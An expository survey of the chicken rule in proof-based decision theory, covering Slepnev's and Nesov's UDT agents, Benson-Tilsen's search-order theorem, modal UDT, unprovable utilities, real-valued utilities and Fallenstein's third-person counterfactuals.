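Another reader noticed that the two lemmas together prove "A() = 1". If that proof could be carried out in PA, PA would also prove "A() ≠ 2", and the agent would take both boxes. It can't be, because Lemma 2 states that certain sentences have no PA proof. Someone using a stronger system, such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), can carry out the proof and predict the agent's choice, because ZFC can prove that PA is sound. An agent could search for proofs in ZFC instead, but then a proof that it chooses correctly would have to assume that ZFC is sound.

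### In what sense the choice is optimal

The rule lets Slepnev define an optimal decision in a deterministic universe as taking the action that PA proves to be best, if PA proves this of any action. The definition depends on the proof system, since another system may prove more or less about an action's consequences.

Once the agent has taken the closed box, "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" and "A() = 2 → U() = 42" are both vacuously true. But PA proves only the first, so provability now separates the sensible conditional from the absurd one.

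Slepnev hoped that the universes his agent can handle would roughly match the "fair" decision problems, in which the utility depends only on the action. He did not think a universe that rewards an agent for having a particular source code was a good test, because such a universe can be designed to punish any decision theory. He admitted that he had no strong argument that his model captured the informal idea of fairness.

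Nesov at first thought that the rule might also solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals. Since PA cannot refute "A() = a" for any available action a, one can add that statement to PA as an axiom without creating a contradiction. This gives a consistent theory of what would follow from each action, using only a description of the actual world.

He soon decided it was less interesting than he had suspected. An easier way to get consistent theories of this kind is to replace A() throughout the universe with another program that has the same output but that PA cannot analyse. But this requires finding every place where the world depends on A(), which is the problem counterfactuals were supposed to solve. An agent with the chicken rule avoids this search by making itself impossible for PA to predict. However, the resulting theory contains only what PA could already derive from "A()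 = a", and its consistency doesn't guarantee that it is a reasonable picture of what would happen.

Nesov also noted that it was unclear how to do this from the outside, for a program one cannot change. An example from Soares and Fallenstein shows why that matters. A program always returns Low, although High, Med and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. Someone uses proof search to find what its best action would have been. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". A search that tries the outcome 3 first, and considers Med before High, will identify Med as the best action. The program contains no chicken rule, and adding one would make it a different program.

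### A version with bounded proofs

An agent without an oracle needs to know when to stop searching. Slepnev gave a method in March 2012 in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, for which he shared the credit with Nesov:

```
A():
    1. find a proof of "A() = a → U() = u" for each action a
       let L be the length of the longest of these proofs
    2. if "A() ≠ a" has a proof shorter than 10^L for some a, return a
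    3. return the action with the highest u
```

The agent looks for proofs about utilities before it applies the chicken rule. The proofs it finds determine how far the rule has to reach, so the programmer does not need to set that limit in advance.

Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem this agent finds a spurious proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 0". The proof must include the statement it proves, which refers to the universe program, so L is probably greater than the length of U()'s source code. For a universe this simple, the intended proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10" is then well under 10^L in length. Together, the two proofs give a proof of "A() ≠ 10" that is only slightly longer than their combined length. The agent would find it in step 2 and take the 10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, the agent therefore never finds the spurious proof in step 1.

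Assuming that PA is consistent would be enough here. The agent's whole run, including its failure to find certain proofs below the limit, is a finite computation, so PA can check each step and prove which action the agent returns. If the agent took the 10 because PA had proved "A() ≠ 10", PA would also prove "A() = 10", which would make PA inconsistent. By the same reasoning, if the agent takes the 10 in the normal way, PA can prove "A() ≠ 5" by simulating the run, but that proof is too long for the agent to have found while deciding.

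A reader asked why the limit had to grow as fast as 10^L when L + 1 seemed to work just as well. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice and said the larger limit was mainly for reassurance and to make the agent easier to reason about. Another comment explained more fully that, with L + 1, two proofs of different utilities for the same action might have lengths L and L + 10, and such a small difference is no reason to trust the shorter one. With 10^L, the agent accepts the first utility it finds and then forces any competing proof to be vastly longer.

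The method can still fail if the intended proof is exponentially longer than a spurious one. Slepnev thought that one could probably construct such a universe, but he had not found an example. His proof also depends on how the universe program is written, and it may fail for a logically equivalent program. He did not mind this, because two universe programs are logically equivalent if they return the same value, and he did not want all such programs to count as the same decision problem.

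Christopher King arrived at the rule independently in 2023 and learned from Nesov that it already had a name. His agent considers one action at a time and searches PA's proofs in order of length, both for a proof of the action's utility and for a proof that it will not take the action. If it finds a proof that it won't take the action, it immediately takes it. If it finds a utility, it finishes checking proofs of that length and moves on to the next action. So if the shortest proof of an action's utility has length n, any proof that the agent does not take the action must be longer than n. Otherwise the agent would find that proof and take the action, and PA would be inconsistent.

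This prevents the simplest kind of spurious proof, which first shows that A() ≠ a and then derives an arbitrary utility for a. Such a proof contains a proof of "A() ≠ a", so it must be longer than n, and the agent cannot find it first. The agent might still first find a spurious proof that works differently. Combining that proof with the intended one would prove A() ≠ a, but the combined proof could be longer than n, and King's agent would not have searched that far. Slepnev's limit of 10^L also covers this case unless the intended proof is extremely long. King suggested that one could extend his search too, for example by 100 steps, which would give more protection but require more computation.

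Another objection is that the rule blocks proofs about the action but not proofs about things that accompany it. For example, an agent might always picture a number just before choosing it. If brain scans show that it will picture a 5 and no other number, and its design shows that it would picture a 10 before taking the 10, then assuming it takes the 10 leads to a contradiction. The agent could then derive any utility for taking the 10, even though it did not start with a proof about its choice.

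This objection fails against Slepnev's 2011 agent if both facts are theorems of PA, because together they imply "A() ≠ 10", and the oracle reports every consequence of PA's axioms, however indirect. The objection succeeds if the scans supply facts that the agent uses in step 2 but not in step 1, so the rule has to cover every premise the agent uses to work out utilities. It can also succeed against a bounded agent if the proof that connects the picture to the choice is too long for the agent to check. If the scans make it very likely, but not certain, that the agent will take the 5, there is no proof to trigger the rule, and the agent needs a probabilistic version of it.

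## Getting the same protection from the order of the proof search

The agents in the previous section carry out the chicken rule as a separate step. An agent can get much the same protection without that step by asking about utilities in the right order. The agent in the nine-line derivation took the 5-dollar bill because it first asked about the 10 whether taking it yields 0. Benson-Tilsen works out what this kind of agent does under every other order.

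### Which action each order leads to

The agent has a finite number of actions and, for each one, a list of possible utilities. For each action, it asks its provability oracle about the utilities in the order listed and records the first that gets a yes. As before, it then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. If two actions tie, it takes the one that comes later in its list of actions, and "higher" below includes winning a tie this way.

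In this simple universe, the utility depends only on the agent's action, and for each action PA can prove the conditional that gives its true utility. PA can also derive the order of the questions from the agent's code.

For each action, the agent always records either the true utility or its first guess, which is the utility at the top of its list. Suppose an action yields 10, the first guess is 0, and the agent records 3. PA then proves both that the action yields 3 and that it yields 10, so it proves that the agent does not take the action. But then PA also proves that the action yields 0, since it can prove any conditional whose "if" part it can refute, so the agent would have received a yes to its first question and recorded 0.

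Benson-Tilsen defines three relations between actions:

- Action a is *above* action b if a has the higher true utility.
- Action a *dominates* action b if a's true utility and the first guess for a are both higher than the first guess for b.
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

The theorem is that exactly one action is safe and that the agent takes it.

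The proof uses Löb's theorem twice. Suppose a dominates b, and suppose PA proves that the agent does not take b. The agent then records its first guess for b. Whichever number it records for a is higher, so it does not take b. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves that the agent does not take b, then the agent does not take b". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take b. So if PA is sound, the agent never takes an action that another action dominates.

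Suppose the agent takes b even though a is above it. Because PA is sound, the agent must have recorded the true utility of b. It cannot have recorded the true utility of a, which is higher, so it recorded its first guess for a, which must be lower than b's true utility. The first guess for a must also be lower than the first guess for b. Otherwise, a proof that the agent does not take b would make it record its first guess for b and choose something else, and by Löb's theorem PA would again prove a falsehood. So b dominates a.

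The agent's choice is therefore safe. It is the only safe action, because for any two actions, the lower one is safe only if it dominates the upper one, and the upper one is safe only if the lower one does not dominate it.

With the two bills, the 10 is above the 5, so the result depends on whether the 5 dominates the 10. The 5 dominates if the first guess for the 10 is lower than both 5 and the first guess for the 5.

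| First guess for the 5 | First guess for the 10 | Does the 5 dominate the 10? | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | yes | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | yes | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | only if the 5 wins ties | whichever wins ties |
| 0 | 10 | no | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | no | 10 |

The top row shows the search order that leads the agent to take the 5 in the nine-line derivation. In the bottom row, the agent starts with the highest possible utility for both bills and takes the 10.

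Benson-Tilsen also considers an agent whose first guess for every action's utility is infinity, a symbol that counts as higher than any number. No universe gives infinite utility, so if PA proves that taking an action would give it, PA has also proved that the agent does not take that action. The agent would then record infinity for the action and take either it or another action with the same record. In both cases it would take an action that PA had proved it does not take, which cannot happen if PA is sound. Guessing infinity first therefore gives the same protection as the chicken rule.

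### Why only the optimistic order is sure to work

In the table, a first guess of 10 for the 10-dollar bill is enough, whatever the agent guesses for the 5. But a designer who knew in advance which action needed the high guess would not need the agent. Benson-Tilsen therefore considers a designer who knows only the available actions and the possible utilities. An order guarantees the best result in that case only if the first guesses are all infinity or, if there is a highest possible utility, all that utility. Benson-Tilsen calls this corollary "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win".

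To see why, suppose the agent's lowest first guess is 50, for action b, and some other action a might yield 60. Since the first guess for a is at least as high as the one for b, a dominates b, and the agent never takes b, even though b might yield a million.

The argument assumes that b could yield more than a does. This may be false if there is a highest possible utility, and the corollary is then slightly too strong. Suppose the only possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, and there are two actions, with ties going to action 2. An agent whose first guess is 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2 violates the corollary's condition, yet it always does as well as possible, because action 1 dominates action 2 only when action 1 yields 10, the highest possible utility.

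The word "only" also depends on the agent's design. The corollary applies to agents that record one utility for each action and know their own search order. It does not cover Slepnev's 2010 agent, which collects every proof up to a limit before choosing, or an agent whose search order cannot be worked out in PA.

A more general theorem drops the fixed search order. It covers any agent that learns about the universe only by asking which utilities PA can prove for each action, and that halts whatever answers it might get. If utilities have no upper limit and such an agent does as well as possible in every universe that only assigns a number to each action, it must play chicken, meaning that it checks the actions one at a time, takes any action that PA proves it won't take, and otherwise takes the action with the highest provable utility. The proof again relies on Löb's theorem. If an agent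 fails to play chicken in some universe, PA can prove that it avoids a certain action, and the proof does not depend on what that action yields. The agent will therefore still avoid the action in another universe where it yields an enormous reward.

Benson-Tilsen objects to the chicken rule, but he takes the corollary as a small piece of evidence that logically omniscient agents may need it. An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every consequence of its beliefs, as an agent with a provability oracle does for PA. He hoped that a theory of agents without logical omniscience would give them a better way to reason about actions they do not take.

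### Modal UDT

In 2014 Slepnev rewrote his oracle agent in provability logic, a logic whose sentences consist of variables, the usual connectives such as "not" and "implies", and the box □. The smallest example in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* is an agent that consists of a single sentence A. The agent acts if A is true and does nothing if A is false, and it wants another sentence, O, to be true:

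```
A ↔ □(A → O)
```

The agent acts exactly when PA proves that acting brings about O. Suppose O is "not A", so that the agent gets what it wants only by not acting. "A → not A" is equivalent to "not A", so the definition becomes A ↔ □(not A). The agent acts if and only if PA proves that it does not act, which is the chicken rule. If PA had such a proof, PA could also prove that the agent acts and would be inconsistent. So A is false, and the agent gets what it wants.

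The full version, modal UDT, handles any finite number of actions and outcomes. It searches from the best outcome down:

```
A():
    for each outcome, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A() = a → this outcome occurs", return a
    return a default action
```

In Slepnev's wording, the agent collects every provable pair of an action and an outcome, then chooses the pair with the best outcome. Apart from ties, the result is the same.

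One advantage of the new form is that provability logic is decidable, so an ordinary program can determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. In the comments on *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, a 2018 LessWrong post, the post's author doubted this, since one can ask whether PA proves that a given program halts, and no program can answer all questions of that kind. Slepnev replied that he was referring to provability logic, whose sentences cannot describe arbitrary programs. A computer can work out what modal UDT would do in a decision problem written in this logic, even though the agent's definition calls for an oracle. The drawback, as Slepnev admitted, is that the real world looks less like a modal formula than like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by local rules.

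### Is the chicken rule gone?

Modal UDT has no step that looks for proofs of "A() ≠ a". In the comments on his post, Slepnev wrote that the chicken rule "is gone now" and that he couldn't remember why they had needed it. Abram Demski replied that the algorithm implicitly contains a sort of chicken rule. Benja Fallenstein also described the algorithm as playing chicken implicitly, and had learned this idea from Will Sawin. Fallenstein added that the 2011 agent looked for only one utility for each action.

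Slepnev, Demski and Fallenstein agree about how the algorithm works. If PA proves "A() ≠ a", it also proves that a leads to every outcome, including the best one. The loop checks the best outcome first, so it will return a in its first round unless it reaches another action that provably leads to that outcome before it reaches a. Slepnev is right that the agent needs no separate rule, and Demski and Fallenstein are right that proving the agent won't take an action gives it a reason to take that action.

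With the two bills, the best outcome is 10 dollars. Suppose the loop considers the 5 first. It checks whether PA proves "A() = 5 → U() = 10". PA proves that taking the 5 yields 5 dollars, so if it also proved this statement, it would prove that the agent does not take the 5. But the agent would then take the 5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA proves no falsehoods, the loop finds no proof. It moves on to "A() = 10 → U() = 10", finds a proof and returns 10.

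If the loop considers the 10 first, it returns 10 at its first question. PA can verify this short run, so it proves that the agent does not take the 5, and therefore also that if the agent takes the 5, it gets 10 dollars. This is a spurious counterfactual, but it does no harm because the agent already has the best outcome. Slepnev had claimed that such sentences would be unprovable. Fallenstein used this case to correct him, and Slepnev accepted that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals.

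The example also shows how the implicit rule differs from the explicit one. If PA is sound, it can never prove which action an agent takes when the agent uses the explicit rule and has at least two actions. PA can prove which action modal UDT takes, but only if modal UDT gets the best outcome.

*A simple approach to 5-and-10* describes a different agent that, like modal UDT, judges each action by the best result it can prove for it. The agent looks for functions f that assign a utility to each action and for which PA proves U() = f(A()). If it stops at the first such function, it may find one that assigns 5 to the 5-dollar bill and 0 to the 10, and Löb's theorem leads it to take the 5. Instead, the agent finds every such function and gives each action the highest utility that any of them assigns to it. The correct function is among them, so the 10 gets a value of at least 10. The agent would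 take the 5 only if some function assigned at least 10 to it. But taking the 5 would pay only 5, so that function would be wrong. Since a sound system does not prove wrong functions, the agent does not take the 5.

### Problems in which only the action matters

Modal UDT does as well as any agent can on a large class of problems, called *extensional* problems, provided that its proof system is strong enough for the problem. In an extensional problem, the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it decides. A problem is *provably extensional* if PA can prove that it is extensional. This is one way to make precise the "fair" problems that Slepnev had in mind in 2011.

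An extensional problem amounts to a table listing one outcome for each action. PA may be unable to prove which table is correct, even if it can prove that there is one. For example, the better of two actions might depend on whether PA is consistent. By the optimality theorem, for every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence that one can add to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the stronger system, gets the best outcome available to any agent.

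The simplest proof adds the table itself to the proof system. The stronger system then proves that the best action leads to the best available outcome, so the loop stops when it reaches that proof, if not earlier. If it stops earlier, the action it returns must lead to an outcome at least as good, because the system is sound.

The extra axiom doesn't have to be about the problem, so the theorem is less trivial than it looks when the axiom gives the agent the answers. Let PA+1 be PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent", let PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. For any problem in provability logic, some system in this series is strong enough to work out the table, and so are all the later ones. Modal UDT therefore needs only enough of these consistency axioms, and how many is enough depends on the problem.

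Another version of the theorem compares modal UDT with a rival decision theory written in the same logic. Suppose modal UDT's proof system is sound and can prove which action the rival takes in a provably extensional problem and which outcome the rival gets. By extensionality, the system can then prove that modal UDT would get the same outcome from the same action. The loop stops at that outcome or one at least as good, so modal UDT never does worse than the rival.

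However, no single agent can do best on every extensional problem. For any agent E, one can construct an "evil" problem on which E does worse than some other agent. The player gets the second-best outcome if its action matches what E would do in the same situation, and the best outcome otherwise. This rule is the same for all players and depends only on their actions, so the problem is extensional. E always matches itself and gets the second-best outcome, while a simple program that always returns some other action gets the best.

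Suppose E is modal UDT with PA as its proof system, and there are two actions. PA proves that E will get the second-best outcome whatever it does. PA could therefore prove that an action leads to the best outcome only if it refuted that action, meaning it proved that E does not take it. E would then take an action that PA had refuted. Since PA is sound, this does not happen, so E moves on to the second-best outcome and returns action 1. PA cannot prove that E will do this, because it cannot prove that it refutes neither action. PA+2 can prove both, so modal UDT with PA+2 as its proof system proves that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and takes it. But this stronger agent has an evil problem of its own, which only a different agent can beat.

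The optimality theorem holds for each problem separately, so these examples don't contradict it. Whether they count against E is debatable. Other agents do better, but E could not have done better by choosing differently, because the prediction in the problem would have changed with its choice. An agent that does better may simply know more than E, and if E's proof system is strong enough to predict that agent, E can do at least as well.

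The theorem does not cover universes that depend on what PA can prove about the agent, since two agents can take the same action even if PA can prove this about only one of them. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* examines an "escalating" version of modal UDT that uses a stronger system for each successive proof search, so that later searches can assume the earlier systems are consistent. In environments that predict the agent by searching for proofs, this version can do worse than a program that always returns the same action. Ordinary modal UDT also takes the worse action in a variant of the five-and-ten problem where the payoff depends on what PA can prove about its choice.

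## Actions whose utility cannot be proved

Modal UDT always returns an action, because it has a default for when its proof search fails. Slepnev's 2011 agent has no default. In its second step, it looks for a provable utility for each action. If it finds none for some action, its instruction in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". The agent then makes no choice, even if it has found utilities for all the other actions.

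If PA is sound, the chicken rule ensures that PA proves at most one utility for each action, but PA may still prove none. PA proves "A() = a → U() = u" exactly when U() returns u in every model of PA in which the agent takes a. The chicken rule guarantees that, for each action, there is at least one model in which the agent takes it. If U() returns different values in the models in which the agent takes a, PA proves no utility for a.

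### A reward that depends on the consistency of PA

Consider a universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it is not:

```
U():
    if PA is consistent: return 10 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    if it is not:        return 10 if A() = 2, otherwise 0
```

U() can call the oracle to find out whether PA proves a contradiction. PA is consistent, so action 1 has utility 10 and action 2 has utility 0. PA can prove the utility of action 2, even though it cannot prove its own consistency, because the chicken rule links the agent's choice to the consistency of PA.

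Suppose the agent checks action 1 first in step 1 and breaks ties in step 3 by taking action 1. In a model where PA is inconsistent, every sentence has a "proof", including "A() ≠ 1". The agent then returns 1 at its first check and gets 0, so PA cannot prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10". PA can formalize this reasoning to prove that the agent takes action 2 only if PA is consistent. It therefore proves "A() = 2 → U() = 0".

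PA cannot prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0" either. If it did, both actions would have a proved utility of 0, and the agent would break the tie by taking action 1. It would then get 10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore has no proved utility for action 1, and it gives up.

Whether this universe is unfair depends on the definition of "unfair". Any agent that takes action 1 gets 10, whatever its source code, so the problem is extensional. But by the standard in a comment on Slepnev's post, a problem is fair when there are easy proofs of what each action yields, and PA has no such proof for action 1.

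### Filling in the missing value

A reader of Slepnev's post proposed that the agent assume a utility of 0 for any action without a provable positive utility, reasoning that no value is privileged, so the possibilities average out to 0. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would work but was uncomfortable calling it optimal in a universe where some actions have no provable utility.

In the consistency example, the repair happens to work. Action 1 has an assumed value of 0 and action 2 has a proven value of 0, and the agent breaks the tie in favor of action 1. Adding 100 to every payoff, so that the right action yields 110 and the wrong one 100, should not change the choice. But action 2 then has a proven value of 100 while action 1 still has an assumed value of 0, so the agent takes action 2. An assumed value of 0 is pessimistic if all the payoffs are large and optimistic if they are all negative.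 As the reader worded it, the proposal also raises the value of an action that provably yields −5.

Ignoring actions without a provable utility works no better. In the original example, the agent would then take action 2, the only action with a value, and get nothing.

*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, a 2012 write-up of Slepnev's and Nesov's ideas, describes an agent that chooses between C and D, the moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After a chicken step, the agent takes C if PA proves that C has a higher utility than D, and otherwise defaults to D. This agent always chooses an action, but the default can be wrong. Suppose that choosing C yields 10 if PA is consistent, choosing D yields 10 if PA is inconsistent, and the wrong choice yields 0. For the agent to favour C, PA would have to prove that C yields 10 and D yields 0. But in a model where PA is inconsistent,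 the chicken step returns either C, which yields 0, or D, which yields 10. Either result contradicts that claim, so PA cannot prove it. The agent therefore takes D and, since PA is consistent, gets 0.

A comment on the same write-up suggests that the agent find, for each action, the smallest set of values that provably contains the action's utility. The agent could then rate the action by the average of that set. In the first version of the consistency example, action 1 would get the set {0, 10} and a value of 5, which is greater than 0, so the agent would choose correctly. But the average gives the inconsistency of PA as much weight as its consistency, and nothing in the proofs supports those weights.

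Using a stronger proof system is a more principled repair. PA+1, which adds to PA the assumption that PA is consistent, proves that action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 0, so an agent that uses PA+1 throughout takes action 1. The comparison theorem in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* also implies that modal UDT with PA+1 does at least as well here as a program that always returns 1, because PA+1 proves that this program gets 10. But the designer has to know how strong a system to use. If the reward depends on the consistency of PA+1 instead, PA+1 cannot prove what each action yields, and the agent needs PA+2.

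### Games between different agents

Slepnev's result covers a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of the agent, because PA can prove that they make the same move. A commenter on his post called this case trivial and the case of two different programs moderately difficult. The commenter wrote that "we have no foothold at all" for players with different payoffs.

Even a small difference between the programs can make the agent give up. Suppose Ann and Bob play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Both are three-step agents, and they differ only in step 1, where Ann checks defection first and Bob checks cooperation first. In a model where PA is inconsistent, each returns the action it checks first, so Ann defects and gets 3, while Bob cooperates and gets 0.

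PA cannot prove anything that fails in this model, so the only utility it could prove for Ann's defection is 3, and the only one it could prove for Bob's cooperation is 0. Suppose Ann finds a utility for both of her actions. The value for defection is 3, the highest payoff in the game, so she defects. If PA is sound, she gets 3, which means that Bob cooperates. But Bob would cooperate only if his value for cooperation were at least as high as his value for defection. His value for cooperation can only be 0, and a defector always gets at least 1. So Bob does not cooperate, which means that Ann cannot have found a utility for both actions, and she gives up.

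The order of the checks made no difference in Newcomb's problem, where PA could prove each action's payoff from the code of U() alone. Here Ann's payoff also depends on what Bob does, and PA cannot prove that Bob's move matches hers.

Giving the players different payoffs causes a similar difficulty even if their programs are otherwise the same. They compare different numbers in step 3, so the similarity of their code is not enough to prove in PA that they make the same move. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* lists the Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric payoffs among its open questions.

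It can be hard to tell whether an agent gives up. A reader asked Slepnev how his agent would do against an opponent that cooperates if and only if the other player makes the same move. Slepnev offered a proof that his agent would give up and the opponent would defect. The reader found a fatal mistake in the proof and then argued that some versions of the opponent might well achieve cooperation.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) made progress on games between different programs. It used provability logic to build agents that can cooperate with each other without having the same source code, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. FairBot works in a similar way, but its code tells it to look for a proof of cooperation, so the programmer has already chosen the outcome to aim for. The commenter who called the game between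 two copies trivial made this objection to Löbian cooperation in general. A UDT agent is supposed to work out from U() which outcome to aim for, and it does this by finding parts of the world whose behaviour provably matches its own. That method helps little when the other player is a different program with different goals.

Another approach replaces proofs with probabilities. A player in an infinite game learns to predict the other players if its prior, the probabilities it starts with, gives some chance to the strategies they actually use. Game theorists say that such a prior contains a grain of truth. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players whose beliefs range over that class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) presents a general solution to this problem. The players in this solution can hold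 consistent beliefs about each other without proving what the others will do, but they learn from play, and a single Prisoner's Dilemma has no earlier rounds to learn from.

### Utilities that are real numbers

Step 3 of Slepnev's algorithm assumes that the agent can tell which of two utilities is higher. This is easy for whole numbers and fractions, which have a standard written form. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a LessWrong post from January 2012, points out that this assumption fails for real numbers.

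A program can define a real number by producing its digits one after another. For example, let r be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if n encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute the nth digit by checking whether n encodes such a proof. Since PA is consistent, every digit is 0 and r equals 0, but PA cannot prove that r equals 0. If action 1 yields r and action 2 yields 0, PA can prove a utility for each action but cannot prove that the two utilities are equal.

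An oracle could settle this case by reporting that no digit is ever 1. But the universe program can call the oracle too, and may then produce numbers that are harder to compare. The 2012 post concludes that equality of real numbers is undecidable even with an oracle. An expression for a real number may also refer to A(), so the action the agent has yet to choose can determine which of two utilities is higher.

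The post's solution is to look for lower bounds, and to stop after a fixed time t:

```
A():
    1. for t steps, search for proofs of "A() = a → U() ≥ u",
       where u is a fraction in standard form
    2. return the action with the highest u
```

Suppose action 1 yields π and the only alternative yields 3. PA can prove that action 1 yields at least 3.1, and an agent with enough time will find that proof. The agent doesn't need the exact value of π, because there is always a fraction between two different real numbers.

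This agent also needs no chicken rule, for much the same reason as Slepnev's 2010 agent. In Newcomb's problem, if t is large enough, it will find the proof that taking one box yields at least 1,000,000. Whatever action it then takes has a proven lower bound of at least that much. If PA is sound, that bound is true, so the agent gets at least 1,000,000, which is possible only if it takes one box.

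A reader objected that time might run out before the agent had good enough bounds to separate its actions, and suggested finding an upper and a lower bound for each action and choosing once the ranges no longer overlap. The post's author had already tried this and found that it brings back spurious proofs. Suppose PA quickly proves that the agent does not take one box. The agent can then prove that taking one box yields exactly 0 and that taking both yields exactly 1,000. The ranges do not overlap, so it takes both boxes, and everything PA has proved is true. The agent chooses badly because of the false-looking upper bound on taking one box, which an agent that uses only lower bounds would ignore. An agent that compares ranges therefore needs the chicken rule again.

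### The error that a proof brings about

The time limit t is as arbitrary as the limit on proof length in Slepnev's 2010 agent. In 2013 a LessWrong user proposed an agent with no time limit and no chicken step. It would have a more powerful oracle, which could report the final output of a computation that may revise its output many times but eventually stops. With this oracle, the agent would go through all the lower bounds on utility that PA can prove, each written "A() = a → U() ≥ u". It would then take whichever action had the largest proven bound u, and if no bound was the largest, it would report an error.

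Another user replied that this agent always reports an error. Suppose PA proves that the agent reports an error. An agent that reports an error takes no action, so PA also proves "A() ≠ a" for every action a. PA therefore proves "A() = a → U() ≥ u" for every a and every u. So there is no highest u, and the agent reports an error.

PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E, and if PA is sound, the agent reports an error. The argument does not depend on the universe, so the agent fails even when it only has to choose between $5 and $10.

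The user who made the proposal accepted the argument and saw no way to fix the agent without adding something equivalent to the chicken rule. With the rule, a proof of E would also give a proof, for every action, that the agent does not take it, and the agent would respond by taking one of them. A time limit also blocks the argument, because the agent can find only finitely many bounds before time runs out, and a finite list of numbers always has a highest one.

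### Fully and sufficiently informative problems

If no repair works everywhere, it helps to know when an agent's proofs are good enough to rely on. Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* gives a test. The title refers to asking what would have happened if another agent had acted differently, rather than asking this about oneself while deciding. The optimality result for modal UDT compares modal UDT with other agents, but Fallenstein wanted to compare an agent's action with the other actions open to that agent.

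On this definition, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and does not refute the action itself. There are three possibilities for each action:

- PA proves exactly one outcome for the action, and the action leads to that outcome.
- PA refutes the action, and so proves every outcome for it. Fallenstein calls this not having enough counterfactuals, since the agent takes the action in no model of PA.
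- PA proves no outcome for the action. Its counterfactuals are ambiguous, because different models in which the agent takes it have different outcomes.

In the last two cases, the definition gives no answer. This improves on the search that Soares and Fallenstein criticised, which picked Med as the best action for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program returns neither Med nor High, so Fallenstein's definition gives no answer about what either action would have led to.

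An agent and a universe are together *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. Modal UDT then takes the action that, by this definition, leads to the best outcome. It searches from the best outcome down, so it could stop too early only if PA proved a better outcome for some action than the one the action leads to. This cannot happen, because each action has only one provable outcome.

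This condition is slightly too strict. Modal UDT has no explicit chicken step, so PA may prove that the agent does not take one action if another provably gives the best outcome, as happens with the two bills when the agent considers the 10 first. Fallenstein therefore calls an agent and a universe *sufficiently informative* if they are fully informative or if PA proves that some action gives the best possible outcome. In the second case, the search stops at the best outcome and, since PA is sound, the agent gets it. Fallenstein admits that this optimality result is rather trivial, but it separates the cases where we should expect modal UDT to do well from those where we should not.

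Whether the consistency example is sufficiently informative depends on the order in which modal UDT considers the actions. If it considers action 1 first, it takes action 1 in every model where PA is inconsistent. PA then proves that action 2 yields 0, but the counterfactuals for action 1 are ambiguous. Neither action provably yields 10, so the problem is not sufficiently informative, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 0. If it considers action 2 first, it takes action 2 in every model where PA is inconsistent. PA can then prove that the agent takes action 1 only if PA is consistent, and therefore that action 1 yields 10. The problem is sufficiently informative, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.

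An ambiguous counterfactual is a warning that the agent may choose badly. Fallenstein's test gives no warning when PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, even if one of those outcomes seems wrong.

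## Actions whose provable utility looks wrong

Fallenstein wrote *Third-person counterfactuals* partly to prepare readers for a case in which an action's provable utility looks wrong, and described the case in a follow-up post in 2015. The agent finds exactly one provable utility for each action and takes the action with the higher one, yet it does worse than a program that always returns the other action. The explanation depends on the models of PA in which the agent takes the action it doesn't take in reality.

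### Where the rule finds its counterfactual worlds

PA proves a utility for an action exactly when that utility holds in every model of PA where the agent takes the action, so one can think of these models as the worlds in which it does. Fallenstein calls them "impossible possible worlds", because false statements of arithmetic hold in many of them. The true natural numbers are one of these worlds for the action the agent really takes, but the worlds for an action it refuses are all non-standard.

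The chicken rule also determines what these non-standard models are like. Suppose Slepnev's three-step agent has two actions, a and b, finds a utility for each, and takes a. Any proof that really exists also exists in every non-standard model, so the agent finds the same two utilities there. If it found a different utility for an action as well, PA would prove in that model that the agent does not take the action, and the chicken step would fire. So in any model where the chicken step does not fire, the agent compares the same two numbers and again takes a. It can take b only in a model where PA "proves" that it will not, and it does so because of that proof.

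So an agent that evaluates a refused action this way considers only worlds where its proof system has gone wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with a similar problem, because it can imagine taking the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray has damaged the agent. With the chicken rule, the agent's program is intact, but PA has "proved" a falsehood about it.

The order of the checks in step 1 affects which models have the agent taking the refused action. If the agent checks the refused action first, it takes that action only in models where PA is inconsistent. If it checks the refused action second, it reaches that check only when PA has not refuted the other action. In the models where it then takes the refused action, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not.

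This usually does no harm. With the two bills, PA can prove from the code of U() that it returns 10 whenever A() returns 10, so this holds in every model of PA. Taking the 10 therefore yields 10 dollars in the strange worlds, as it would in the real one. The same is true of Newcomb's problem.

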